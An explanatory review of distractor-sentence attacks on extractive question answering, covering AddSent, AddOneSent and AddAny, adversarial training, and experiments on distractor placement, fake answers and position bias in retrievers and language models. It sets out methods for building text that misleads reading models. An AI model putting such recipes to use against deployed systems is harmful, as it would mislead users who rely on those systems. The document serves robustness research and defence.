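# Adversarial training against distractor sentences in question answering, and why its gains transfer poorly

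## What a distractor sentence is and how it misleads a model

In extractive question answering, a program gets a passage and a question and must answer by picking out a stretch of the passage, called a span. Most research on distractor sentences uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, had crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write more than 100,000 questions about them and highlight each answer in the text. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the word "gravity" in the paragraph's first sentence.

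A distractor sentence is an extra sentence in such a passage that resembles the question but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, give an example from a passage about Super Bowl 50. According to the passage, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. BiDAF, a neural network that did well on SQuAD at the time, answered "John Elway". When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". The new sentence is about another man, another number and a game that does not exist, so nobody who understood it would take it for an answer. "Jeff Dean" is the fake answer, the wrong answer that a distractor offers, which is usually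 of the same type as the right one (a person for a person, a year for a year).

Papers on SQuAD mostly report a score called F1, which measures how many words the predicted answer shares with the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model predicts "monsoon trough". F1 ignores articles and punctuation, so the correct answer has four words. Both predicted words are among them, so precision is 2/2 = 1. The prediction covers two of the four, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, which gives 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67, or 67 on the usual 0 to 100 scale. Under exact match, a stricter metric, this answer would score 0. If a question has several accepted answers, F1 is taken from the best match, and a model's score is the average over all questions.

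### AddSent, AddOneSent and AddAny

Jia and Liang wanted a general procedure for producing distractors for SQuAD questions. Their main one, AddSent, has four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question, so that an answer to the new version does not answer the old one. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. It replaces names and numbers with a close neighbour among GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that put words with similar uses near each other. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the example alone.
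2. It picks a fake answer. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer by hand for each. The correct answer here falls under a type whose fake answer is "Central Park".
3. It combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten grammar rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
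4. People clean up. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer. Between zero and five versions survive.

AddSent then adds each approved version to the end of the passage, runs the model on it, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent instead picks an approved version at random. It does this without querying the model, so every model gets the same sentence.

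AddAny builds a distractor without regard to grammar. It starts from ten random common English words and goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 more random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most lowers the model's expected F1, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The search runs for up to six rounds and stops as soon as the model's top answer shares no word with the correct one. If three rounds fail, the search adds four new random strings. The result is gibberish with many words from the question. AddAny may need thousands of queries per example and requires access to the model's probabilities, while AddSent needs only a handful of the model's answers.

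### When a wrong answer counts against the model

A distractor is a useful test of a model only if the right answer stays right and the added sentence does not mislead people. If the program had left "ABC" and "domestic" in place, the passage would have contained a second valid answer, and a model that chose it would not have made a mistake. Researchers who attack image classifiers hardly face this problem, because pixel noise too faint to see does not change what a photograph shows. In text, one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so Jia and Liang deliberately changed the distractor's meaning and checked that they had changed it enough that it did not answer the question.

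Jia and Liang read 100 AddSent sentences that had misled BiDAF and found only one that a reader could take as a real answer. In that sentence, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which means nearly the same thing. Another seven had small grammatical errors. In 100 AddAny examples, they found no sentence that contradicted the right answer, as expected, since AddAny sentences are gibberish.

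To test the second condition, they had three crowdworkers answer the questions for each passage and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 F1 on ordinary passages, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent. The 13-point fall on AddSent overstates how much the distractors mislead people, because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a passage, and people make careless mistakes whatever the passage contains. If carelessness alone made a group of three go wrong on 5% of passages, and the errors were independent, at least one of five groups would go wrong on about 23% of questions (1 − 0.95⁵). Real mistakes cluster on hard questions, so the true effect is smaller, but it still lowers the AddSent score. AddOneSent uses one version and doesn't pick the worst result, so its fall of 3.4 points is a fairer measure of the distractor's effect on people. A smaller effect is also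 consistent with the errors people made. Among questions that they got right at first and wrong under AddSent, only 27.3% of the wrong answers came from the inserted sentence.

### The 2017 results

Jia and Liang ran AddSent against sixteen published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions, and average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. They had developed the procedure on only four of these models, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of another network, Match-LSTM, but the other twelve also did badly as a group. AddSent picks the worst case for models as well, so the comparison with people should again use AddOneSent. On AddOneSent, the models averaged 46.6, a fall of almost 29 points, while people lost 3.4.

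Clean accuracy, the score on ordinary passages with nothing inserted, poorly predicted which models would score best under attack. The BiDAF ensemble scored 80.0 on ordinary passages and 34.2 under AddSent, while the Dynamic Chunk Reader scored more than ten points lower on ordinary passages but reached 37.8 under AddSent. AddAny was run only on the four main models, and their average F1 under it was 6.7.

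Jia and Liang examined the questions that the four main models had first answered exactly right but then got wrong under AddSent. In 96.6% of these failures, the new answer lay in the inserted sentence. The sentence therefore misled the models directly, rather than just confusing them by making the passage longer, which would have scattered wrong answers over the whole text.

All of these models are now outdated. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 on SQuAD passed the human score of 91.22 in September 2018 and reached 95.38 in 2020. Robustness to distractors lagged well behind. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, tested RoBERTa-base, which was trained on a large body of general text before SQuAD. It scored 91.5 F1 on ordinary passages and 59.7 on AddSent. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh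 (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, still found a gap with the similar ELECTRA-base, which got 85.46% of ordinary questions exactly right and 68.90% of those in AddSent. These models are small by current standards, but larger models still have the problem. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, report drops of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models when the context contains distractors.

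### Overstability, and why SQuAD rewards it

Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, a model's failure to detect that a small change in wording has changed the meaning. They give the example of two sentences, one in which Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and one in which Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. The sentences share most of their words but report different events, and an overstable model treats them as the same. Image classifiers have the opposite fault, oversensitivity, in which their output changes in response to noise that does not change what the image shows.

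The overlap between question and text predicts which distractors work, as it should if models match words. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right under AddSent, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, against 21.0% of those it got wrong. Short questions were also more common among the successes, where 32.7% had eight words or fewer, against 11.8% of the failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question when it builds the distractor. In a short question, that may be the only word that would have tied the distractor to the question, while a long question leaves many others to match.

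*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) used an attribution method to estimate how much each word of a question contributes to the model's output. For a question about whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV, the word "Super" had little weight, and a distractor about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the answer. For a question about where the state of Victoria ranks in Australia, "Australia" had a lot of weight. A distractor about New Zealand failed to change the answer, but a version that kept "Australia", placed at the start of the passage, succeeded. In 1,000 cases, 63% of the attacks failed when the distractor lacked a noun or adjective with high weight, and 40% failed otherwise.

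Models learn to read this way largely because of how SQuAD is built. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that every SQuAD passage is guaranteed to contain the answer. A model therefore never has to check whether a span answers the question, and can score well by choosing the span that seems most related. When they added questions with no answer in the passage, a system that scored 85.8 F1 on the original SQuAD scored only 66.3 on the new version. About half of the wrong answers to the unanswerable questions were phrases that crowdworkers had marked as plausible but wrong.

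In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) describe the shortcut as choosing a phrase of the right type that is close to words from the question. Asked when building activity took place on St. Kazimierz Church, a program can take the dates next to the church's name without following the history. The researchers built a simple network, FastQA, and gave it a feature that marks whether each word of the passage also occurs in the question. This feature raised F1 from 58.2 to 71.8. The shortcut would have produced 44 of the 50 correct answers they examined. A careful reader would also get those 44 right, so they do not prove on their own that FastQA used the shortcut. The errors are better evidence, since the researchers traced 35 of 55 directly to the shortcut. A distractor from AddSent fits the shortcut because it has a phrase of the right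 type surrounded by words from the question.

Word matching probably doesn't fully explain why distractors mislead models. Jia and Liang also ran a variant of AddAny that uses only common English words, without deliberately including words from the question, and average F1 on the four main models still fell to 46.1. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found a similar effect in newer language models, which become more likely to output words that appear in a distracting context, even when that context is a single random token (a word or piece of a word).

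### Training on distractors

The obvious defense is to show the model such sentences during training. In work on distractors, adversarial training means training on ordinary examples plus examples that have a distractor inserted but are still labeled with the correct answer. The passage about Super Bowl 50 would appear once unchanged and once with the sentence about Jeff Dean added, and the target would be "John Elway" both times.

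"Adversarial training" also refers to a different technique that is easily confused with this one. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) leave the text alone and change the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in the network. At each training step they compute the gradient g, the direction in which changing the vectors would increase the model's error fastest. They shift the vectors a small fixed distance ε in that direction, by ε·g/‖g‖, and train the model to give the right output anyway. The shifted vectors don't correspond to any real words, so an attacker couldn't type them. Miyato and colleagues use the method to make the model generalise better, and say they do not intend it as a defense.

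Adversarial training that shifts word vectors does little against distractors. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) combined two such methods and raised the AddSent score of BERT, another pretrained network, from 61.0 to 63.5. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 91.4 to 92.4, and they attributed the AddSent gain largely to that general improvement. In Yang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, the standard method raised RoBERTa-base's score from 59.7 to 63.2. Shifting word vectors by ε is very different from adding a sentence about the wrong quarterback, so there was never much reason to expect training on one to help much with the other.

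Training on inserted sentences at least addresses the right problem. Jia and Liang tried it on BiDAF in the same 2017 paper, but most of the gains vanished when they moved the sentence and changed the fake answers. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, point out that AddSent always puts the distractor last and takes its fake answers from a short fixed list. Both are cues, surface features that let a model identify the distractor without reading its meaning. A model trained on such data might learn to check whether a sentence concerns the right man and the right game, or it might learn to skip the last sentence and never answer "Jeff Dean". Either habit would earn a good score on AddSent, so the score doesn't show which one the model learned.

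## Where to place the distractor in training passages

Jia and Liang could not afford to run all of AddSent on SQuAD's training set, because crowdworkers would have had to edit and check sentences for almost 90,000 questions. They ran only the three automatic steps, which produced one raw and sometimes ungrammatical distractor per question. They put this distractor at the end of the passage. Then they trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered examples together, and a second on the originals alone as a control.

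Retraining recovered most of the F1 lost to AddSent's distractors. The control scored 75.8 F1 on clean passages and 34.8 on AddSent, a drop of 41.0 points. The retrained model scored 70.4 on AddSent, recovering 35.6 of those points (87%), and 75.1 on clean passages, only 0.7 lower than the control.

Jia and Liang then built a second test, AddSentMod, which differs from AddSent in two superficial ways. The distractor comes first in the passage instead of last, and the fake answers come from a different list. For a question about a person, for example, the fake answer is "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The control scored 34.3 on AddSentMod, about the same as on AddSent, so the new test is no harder for a model that has never trained on distractors. The retrained model scored 39.2. That is 4.9 points higher than the control, or 12% of the 41.5 points the control lost when the distractors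 were added. Jia and Liang took this as a sign that the retrained model had just learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

BiDAF probably learned to combine cues, for example to avoid answering from a last sentence that repeats most of the question, rather than simply to ignore the last sentence. The training data also contained every original passage, and in some of those the last sentence holds the answer. If that were true of one question in ten, a model that never answered from the last sentence would lose about 7.5 points of clean accuracy, but BiDAF lost 0.7.

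A bigger problem is that AddSentMod moves the distractor and changes the fake answer at the same time, so the result cannot show which change made performance drop. This matters when preparing training data because moving the distractor is easy, while varying the fake answers requires a source of new ones.

### Separating position from fake answers

Wang and Bansal ran the missing tests in 2018. They used a stronger network, BiDAF with two additions: self-attention, which lets each word of the passage draw on every other word, and ELMo, which supplies word vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. In January 2018 it ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard. They trained it on three sets of data:

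- SQuAD alone
- SQuAD plus AddSent distractors, always at the end of the passage
- SQuAD plus distractors from their own procedure, AddSentDiverse, which inserts the sentence at a random place and draws fake answers from the whole training set

In the second and third sets, altered passages made up 20% of the data. For testing, they added two variants of AddSent that keep its fake answers and change only the position. AddSentPrepend puts the distractor first, and AddSentRandom puts it anywhere. All four adversarial tests keep the worst result from several versions of each passage, as AddSent does. The F1 scores were:

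| Training data | Clean | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 | 50.20 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 | 64.23 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 | 78.19 |

The model trained only on SQuAD scored between 40 and 43 wherever the distractor was placed. Position alone therefore barely changed how hard the test was, so the large differences in the second row must come from the training.

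The AddSent-trained model scored 79.55 on AddSent, 51.96 when only the distractor's position changed, and 46.85 when the fake answers changed too. Position therefore accounts for 27.6 of the 32.7 points lost, or 84%, and the fake answers account for the other 5.1.

This split could depend on the order of the two changes, and the table has no test with new fake answers and the distractor still at the end. But another comparison gives nearly the same figure. When Wang and Bansal trained with random placement and kept the fixed fake answers, the model scored 73.65 on AddSentMod, 26.8 points above the model trained with the distractor always last.

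The second row also nearly matches the 2017 result. Training on AddSent closed 88% of the gap on AddSent and 11% of the gap on AddSentMod, compared with 87% and 12% for BiDAF. Switching to a much better network did not improve transfer, meaning how well robustness holds on kinds of distractor absent from training.

AddSentRandom provides a rough check on the role of position. A five-sentence passage has six places for a distractor, only one at the end. If the AddSent-trained model scored 79.55 with the distractor at the end and 51.96 with it anywhere else, it would average (79.55 + 5 × 51.96) / 6 = 56.6. Its actual score was 59.03. In 77% of its remaining errors on this test, the model still chose a span inside the distractor, so it was failing in the same way as a model without adversarial training.

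Training on AddSentDiverse worked far better, with all four adversarial scores within 1.5 points of each other. Its AddSent score was 2.6 points below the 79.55 from training on AddSent, but this gap is little reason to reject it. Some of the 79.55 came from a shortcut that works only when the distractor is last, and a model trained on random placement cannot gain those points.

### First, last, middle or random

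AddSentDiverse varies both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so the main table alone doesn't show whether its success comes from placement. Wang and Bansal therefore trained the network on four more versions of the AddSentDiverse data, which by their description differ only in where the distractor goes. They tested each model with the distractor at the end (AddSent) and at the start (AddSentPrepend).

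| Placement in training | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (InsFirst) | 60.22 | 79.81 | 70.02 |
| Last (InsLast) | 79.54 | 51.96 | 65.75 |
| Middle (InsMid) | 74.74 | 74.33 | 74.54 |
| Random (InsRandom) | 76.33 | 77.38 | 76.85 |

A model trained with the distractor always at one end of the passage did well when tested with it at that end and badly with it at the other. InsFirst lost 19.6 points when the distractor moved to the end, and InsLast lost 27.6 when it moved to the start. InsMid did about equally well at both ends, although most of its training distractors were at neither. InsRandom beat InsMid at both ends and had the best average.

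The InsLast scores, 79.54 and 51.96, nearly match the AddSent-trained model's 79.55 and 51.96 in the main table, even though the paper describes different training sets for the two. AddSent uses a short fixed list of fake answers, while the placement experiments vary them. Models trained on different data are unlikely to match this closely by chance. Even InsRandom and AddSentDiverse, which follow the same recipe, differ by 0.6 on AddSent. The InsLast row may therefore repeat the AddSent-trained model's results. If so, it differs from the other three rows in its fake answers as well as its placement, and its average isn't strictly comparable with theirs. The position effect holds either way, because AddSent and AddSentPrepend use the same fake answers, and InsFirst shows the effect in the opposite direction.

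Placing the distractor at random may change the meaning of the original passage, a problem that placing it at the end avoids. Jia and Liang called their choice of the end somewhat arbitrary, but they avoided the middle because a new sentence there can break the link between a pronoun and the name it refers to. Their Super Bowl passage opens with a sentence about Peyton Manning, and the next sentence begins "He is also the oldest quarterback". If a sentence about Jeff Dean came between the two, "he" would refer to Jeff Dean. The correct answer to a question about the oldest quarterback would then change, making the original label wrong.

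An occasional wrong label matters less in training than in a test, where it can cause a right answer to be marked wrong. The damage was probably small, since the score on clean data was 83.49 after training with AddSentDiverse and 83.76 after training with AddSent. Placing the distractor first also avoids separating a pronoun from the noun it refers to, but Jia and Liang note that readers expect the first sentence to state the topic.

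### Predicting the effect of a placement rule

In an appendix, Wang and Bansal propose a simple score to predict which positions a model will learn to discount. In a passage of n sentences, including the distractor, X is the distractor's position counted from the front, starting at 1, and Y is the number of sentences after it, so Y = n − X. X and Y carry different information only because passages vary in length. A distractor at the end always has Y = 0, but its X may be 4 in one passage and 9 in another.

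Wang and Bansal assume that a network which reads in both directions learns both distributions. At test time, its suspicion of sentence a is

P(X = a) + P(Y = n − a).

The first term is the share of training distractors that were in the same position as sentence a, counting from the start of the passage. The second is the share that were in the same position counting from the end. The paper calls the sum a probability, but it can exceed 1, so it is useful only for comparing sentences. Ideally every sentence gets the same score, because then a model can't use position to identify the distractor.

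Suppose that half of the altered training passages have five sentences and half have seven, and that the test passage has five. If the distractor always comes last in training, Y is always 0 and X is 5 half of the time. The last sentence of the test passage then scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The other four sentences score 0, because no distractor in training had X below 5 or Y above 0.

With random placement, the distractor lands in each place with probability 1/5 in the shorter passages and 1/7 in the longer ones. For any a from 1 to 5, P(X = a) is ½ × 1/5 + ½ × 1/7 = 6/35, and P(Y = 5 − a) is also 6/35, so every sentence scores 12/35, or about 0.34. The table also lists the scores for the other two rules.

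| Placement in training | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Sentence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| First | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Random placement isn't perfectly neutral at every passage length. In a test passage of seven sentences, the three middle sentences would score 0.34 and the other four 0.24, because only the longer training passages have a sixth or seventh position. With SQuAD's actual mix of passage lengths, Wang and Bansal found the scores close to uniform.

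Wang and Bansal tested the idea on two more placement rules. InsFront-3 makes the distractor the third sentence, and InsFront-6 makes it the sixth. SQuAD paragraphs typically have three to seven sentences, so the third sentence is sometimes also the last, and a distractor meant for sixth place is at or near the end much more often. Using the real lengths, they predicted that InsFront-3 would do slightly better with the distractor at the end than at the start, and that InsFront-6 would do much better. As predicted, InsFront-3 scored 75.47 on AddSent (distractor at the end) and 72.79 on AddSentPrepend (distractor at the start), a difference of 2.7 points. InsFront-6 scored 77.73 and 64.42, a difference of 13.3.

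So the score gets the direction right, and roughly the size of the imbalance. It is much worse at predicting how well a model does overall. It treats "always first" and "always last" as mirror images, yet one model lost 19.6 points at the opposite end and the other 27.6. In the worked example, the "middle" rule leaves the first sentence with a score of 0, exactly as the "last" rule does, but InsMid scored 74.33 with the distractor in first place and InsLast 51.96. (Longer training passages would raise that 0 slightly, because the middle of a nine-sentence passage is fifth from the end, and so is the first sentence of a five-sentence one.)

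A likely reason is that the formula leaves out how reliable a cue is. The last sentence is easy to locate in any passage, but the middle may be the third sentence in one passage and the fifth in another. A network that can't rely on position has to reject the distractor some other way, which will also work when the distractor is at the start or end of the passage.

### Position as a cue without any distractor

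Models pick up position just as readily when nobody has inserted anything. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, kept only those SQuAD training questions whose answer lies in the first sentence, 28,263 of 87,599, and trained three models on them. One was BiDAF and another was BERT. The third was XLNet, a pretrained network that encodes the distance between words instead of their absolute place. For comparison, they trained each model on the same number of questions drawn at random. These are the F1 scores on ordinary SQuAD test questions:

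| Model | Random questions | First-sentence questions | …tested on answers in the first sentence | …tested on answers elsewhere | First-sentence questions, sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.52 | 27.92 | 72.91 | 4.34 | 65.20 |
| BERT | 85.06 | 37.48 | 85.81 | 12.12 | 81.90 |
| XLNet | 88.32 | 45.27 | 87.24 | 16.77 | 86.18 |

Training on the skewed selection lowered BERT's score by almost 48 points. BERT still answered well when the answer was in the first sentence, but almost never otherwise. The first column shows that all three networks can learn SQuAD from this many questions, so the failure comes from where the answers were in the training passages.

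The last column is close to a random-placement experiment. Ko and colleagues kept the same questions and answers but shuffled the sentences of each training passage, and most of the loss disappeared. They don't recommend this as a general fix, because a model trained on shuffled passages can't learn to connect sentences. This is a more severe form of the pronoun problem and may explain why BERT stayed three points below the comparison model.

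Ko and colleagues also trained BERT on answers from later sentences. It scored 43.14 when every training answer was in the second sentence, 52.89 for the third, 58.01 for the fourth and 66.69 for the fifth or later, even though these training sets were smaller. Because sentence lengths vary, the word position where the fifth sentence starts is much less predictable than where the second starts. This fits the InsMid result, where a position that varied from passage to passage was a poor cue.

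Where answers appear in SQuAD passages may also help explain why InsFirst transferred better than InsLast. About a third of SQuAD's answers are in the first sentence, and 80% of the InsFirst training passages had nothing inserted. A model that learned to ignore the first sentence would have made many errors on those passages.

When moving the text is undesirable, Ko and colleagues change the training objective instead. During training, they add a bonus to the model's log probability for each word, based only on how often answers fall in sentences at that position in the passage. Because the bonus already favors the first sentence, the network gains less by learning that preference itself. They remove the bonus at test time.

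In the first-sentence data, the bonus is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others. This raised BERT's score only from 37.48 to 42.24. Letting the network scale the bonus for each example raised the score to 81.64, with an average scale of 7.42. A bonus of 1 multiplies a word's weight relative to other words by e, or about 2.7, which is far too little when the answer is always in the first sentence. A bonus of 7.42 multiplies it by about 1,700. Trained on all of SQuAD, where the skew was mild, BERT scored 88.44 with the scaled bonus and 88.63 without it, so the method did almost no harm.

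### Position effects in newer models

The closest recent parallel to the placement experiments comes from dense retrievers, which turn questions and documents into vectors and return the documents whose vectors are nearest to the question's. Many of them favor documents with the relevant text near the beginning. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped SQuAD questions by where the answer starts. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 85.2 out of 100 on a ranking measure when the answer started in the first 100 characters, but 71.1 when it started after the first 500. Scores for rerankers, which read the question and the passage together, barely changed.

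Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested where the preference comes from by fine-tuning eight pretrained models four times each, on about 41,000 questions each time. Three of the runs kept the relevant text in the first, middle or last third of the document, and the other spread it evenly. All eight models came to favor whichever part their training had favored, including the largest, which has 1.1 billion parameters and no explicit encoding of word position.

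When the answer started in the first 100 characters, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on endings, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer came after the first 500 characters, the model scored 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on endings. Training on an even mix of positions reduced the relative gap between a model's scores at its best and worst positions by 57 to 87% on the SQuAD questions, compared with each model's worst skewed version. The even mix also gave the best average score in five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the best in the other three.

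Yu and colleagues explain this as a shortcut. A model can use position to tell right documents from wrong ones if the two differ in position during training. Balancing position leaves only the content to learn from. A benchmark with skewed positions can hide a model's reliance on the shortcut. On FEVER, a fact-checking collection whose evidence sits mostly near the beginning of documents, the models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491, compared with 0.357 for those trained evenly across positions.

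In language models, the skew can get into the training data by accident. *KVLink* (2025), a paper on reusing stored computations between prompts, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to answer questions from retrieved documents. The search engine usually ranked the document with the answer near the top, so the model learned to look there, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the right document came later. *KVLink* therefore shuffled the documents in its training data. *PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the performance of conventionally fine-tuned models fell by up to 90% when the relevant information moved to a different position at test time.

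Large models as released are much less sensitive to where the answer appears. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed one document containing the answer among 19 irrelevant ones and moved it through five positions. In English, accuracy varied by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Earlier work found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. Accuracy varied even less when DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering. However, the 19 irrelevant documents were chosen at random, and a document that resembles the question would be a harder test.

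Even some large models can pick up a position preference from a prompt. Li and colleagues also moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions from A to D. The gap between DeepSeek-V3.2's best and worst positions was 1.6 points without examples and 10.1 points when the prompt included five example questions answered with only the correct letter. Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven spread of correct letters in such examples may be responsible. The same examples narrowed GPT-5.2's gap from 3.6 points to 2.2. When the examples also showed the reasoning, the gap was 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8.1 for GPT-5.2, so the effect depends on both the model and the kind of example. A model with little position bias on release could still acquire some from skewed fine-tuning data, and placing distractors at random takes so little effort that there is no good reason not to do it.

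All of these experiments move the right answer. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) also moved the distractor, a whole passage that looks relevant but doesn't contain the answer. They put one highly distracting passage among weakly distracting ones and measured the probability that Qwen 2.5 7B would answer when it should have declined. The probability was 36 to 44% with the strong distractor at the beginning or end of the list, and 28 to 34% with it in the middle. Before adversarial training, the network that Wang and Bansal tested had shown hardly any such difference between positions.

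The right passage also tends to work best at the edges of the prompt. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* found this for Qwen, and *The Powerless Noise* (2026) found that two older models, Llama2 and MPT, did best with the right document next to the question and worst with it in the middle. But when Cuconasu and colleagues put the most promising passages from real search results at the edges, the system did no better than with random order. Search engines rank the most distracting passages near the top along with the right ones, so this ordering favors both. The team argues that better retrieval and greater robustness to distraction would help more than rearranging the passages.

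## What the distractor should say

Random placement removes one of the two cues in AddSent's training data. The other cue is the fake answer, which is the same for every question of a given type. TextFlint's *MRC Sample Class*, which borrows heavily from AddSent's published code, contains a version of AddSent's list of fake answers. It uses "Jeff Dean" for people, "Chicago" for places and "Stark Industries" for organizations. Many questions that begin with "how many" get "42", many singular nouns get "hamster", and anything that fits no other rule gets "aliens". This version has only 20 different fake answers.

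A model can lower its training error by never choosing "Jeff Dean", and this barely lowers its accuracy on ordinary passages because they hardly ever mention him. "Chicago" is harder to rule out because it is sometimes the correct answer.

Wang and Bansal remove the cue by taking fake answers from SQuAD itself. They sort the answers in the training set by type, and for each distractor they pick a random answer of the same type as the correct one. For example, the correct answer to "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" is Prague. AddSent always uses Chicago as the fake answer, as in "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." AddSentDiverse might use Lisbon instead, and it might use Prague as the fake answer to another question.

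A model now has little to gain from learning to reject particular names. Every training passage has a correct answer, but only the altered 20% also have a fake one. Correct and fake answers come from the same pool, so on average an answer in the pool is correct about five times as often as it is fake. A model that learned never to answer "Prague" would usually make more errors than it avoided.

### Fixed and varied fake answers compared

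Wang and Bansal measured how much the fixed list matters by training one model with it and another with varied fake answers. They tested both models on AddSentPrepend and AddSentMod, which put the distractor first and differ only in their fake answers.

| Fake answers in training | AddSentPrepend (AddSent's list) | AddSentMod (a different list) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 77.37 | 73.65 | 3.72 |
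| Varied | 77.45 | 77.06 | 0.39 |

The model trained on the fixed list relied on it only a little. Moving the distractor to the other end of the passage had lowered scores by 19.6 or 27.6 points, five to seven times as much as changing the fake answers did here. Even with unfamiliar fake answers, the model scored 31.7 points higher than the one trained on SQuAD alone, which got 41.96 on AddSentMod. Most of what it had learned was therefore not a list of names to avoid.

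Position is probably the stronger cue because one rule covers every distractor. Recognizing the fake answers takes about 20 rules, some of which would cause errors on ordinary passages. Varying the fake answers is still worthwhile, since the replacements are already in the training set and the score on the familiar list didn't fall.

### Antonyms and word vectors

With both cues gone, the model still scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on clean passages (76.95 against 83.49). Its clean accuracy was also 1.2 points lower than that of the model trained on SQuAD alone. Wang and Bansal suspected that part of the problem was the network's input word vectors, which don't distinguish well between a word and its opposite.

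Methods like GloVe compute a word's vector from the words that appear around it. "Expensive" and "inexpensive" both describe restaurants, hotels and cars, so their vectors end up close together. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) show in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* that the nearest GloVe neighbor of "east" is "west", and that the five nearest neighbors of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". A network that uses such vectors to compare a question with a passage will score "foreign television distribution" as a good match for "domestic television distribution".

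Names and numbers have the same problem, and AddSent exploits it by replacing them with others whose GloVe vectors are nearby. These replacements are especially hard to distinguish from the originals for a network that takes GloVe vectors as input.

One remedy is to change the vectors. Mrkšić and colleagues took known antonym pairs from WordNet and a database of paraphrases and pushed their vectors apart. The penalty for a pair of antonyms u and w is

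max(0, cos(u, w)),

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Minimizing it pushes the two vectors towards a right angle. Two other terms pull synonyms together and preserve the distances between neighboring words. The correlation between GloVe similarities and human ratings of similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58, and the nearest neighbors of "east" became "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly".

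Wang and Bansal kept the word vectors unchanged and gave the network the missing information through two extra yes-or-no indicators for each word in the question and the passage. The first is on if any of the word's synonyms in WordNet occurs in the other text, and the second is on if any of its antonyms does. In the example about ABC, the antonym indicator is on for "domestic" in the question and "foreign" in the distractor. It is off for "ABC" and "NBC", because the name of a television network has no antonym.

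### What the indicators added

Wang and Bansal trained the network with and without the indicators, on SQuAD alone and with AddSentDiverse distractors added:

| Indicators | Training | Clean | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | SQuAD alone | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| No | With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| Yes | SQuAD alone | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| Yes | With AddSentDiverse | 84.49 | 78.91 |

They conclude that the indicators help only when combined with adversarial training. Ordinary SQuAD has few examples in which paying attention to an antonym would prevent a mistake, so the network doesn't learn to use the indicator. Adding distractors to the training data supplies many more.

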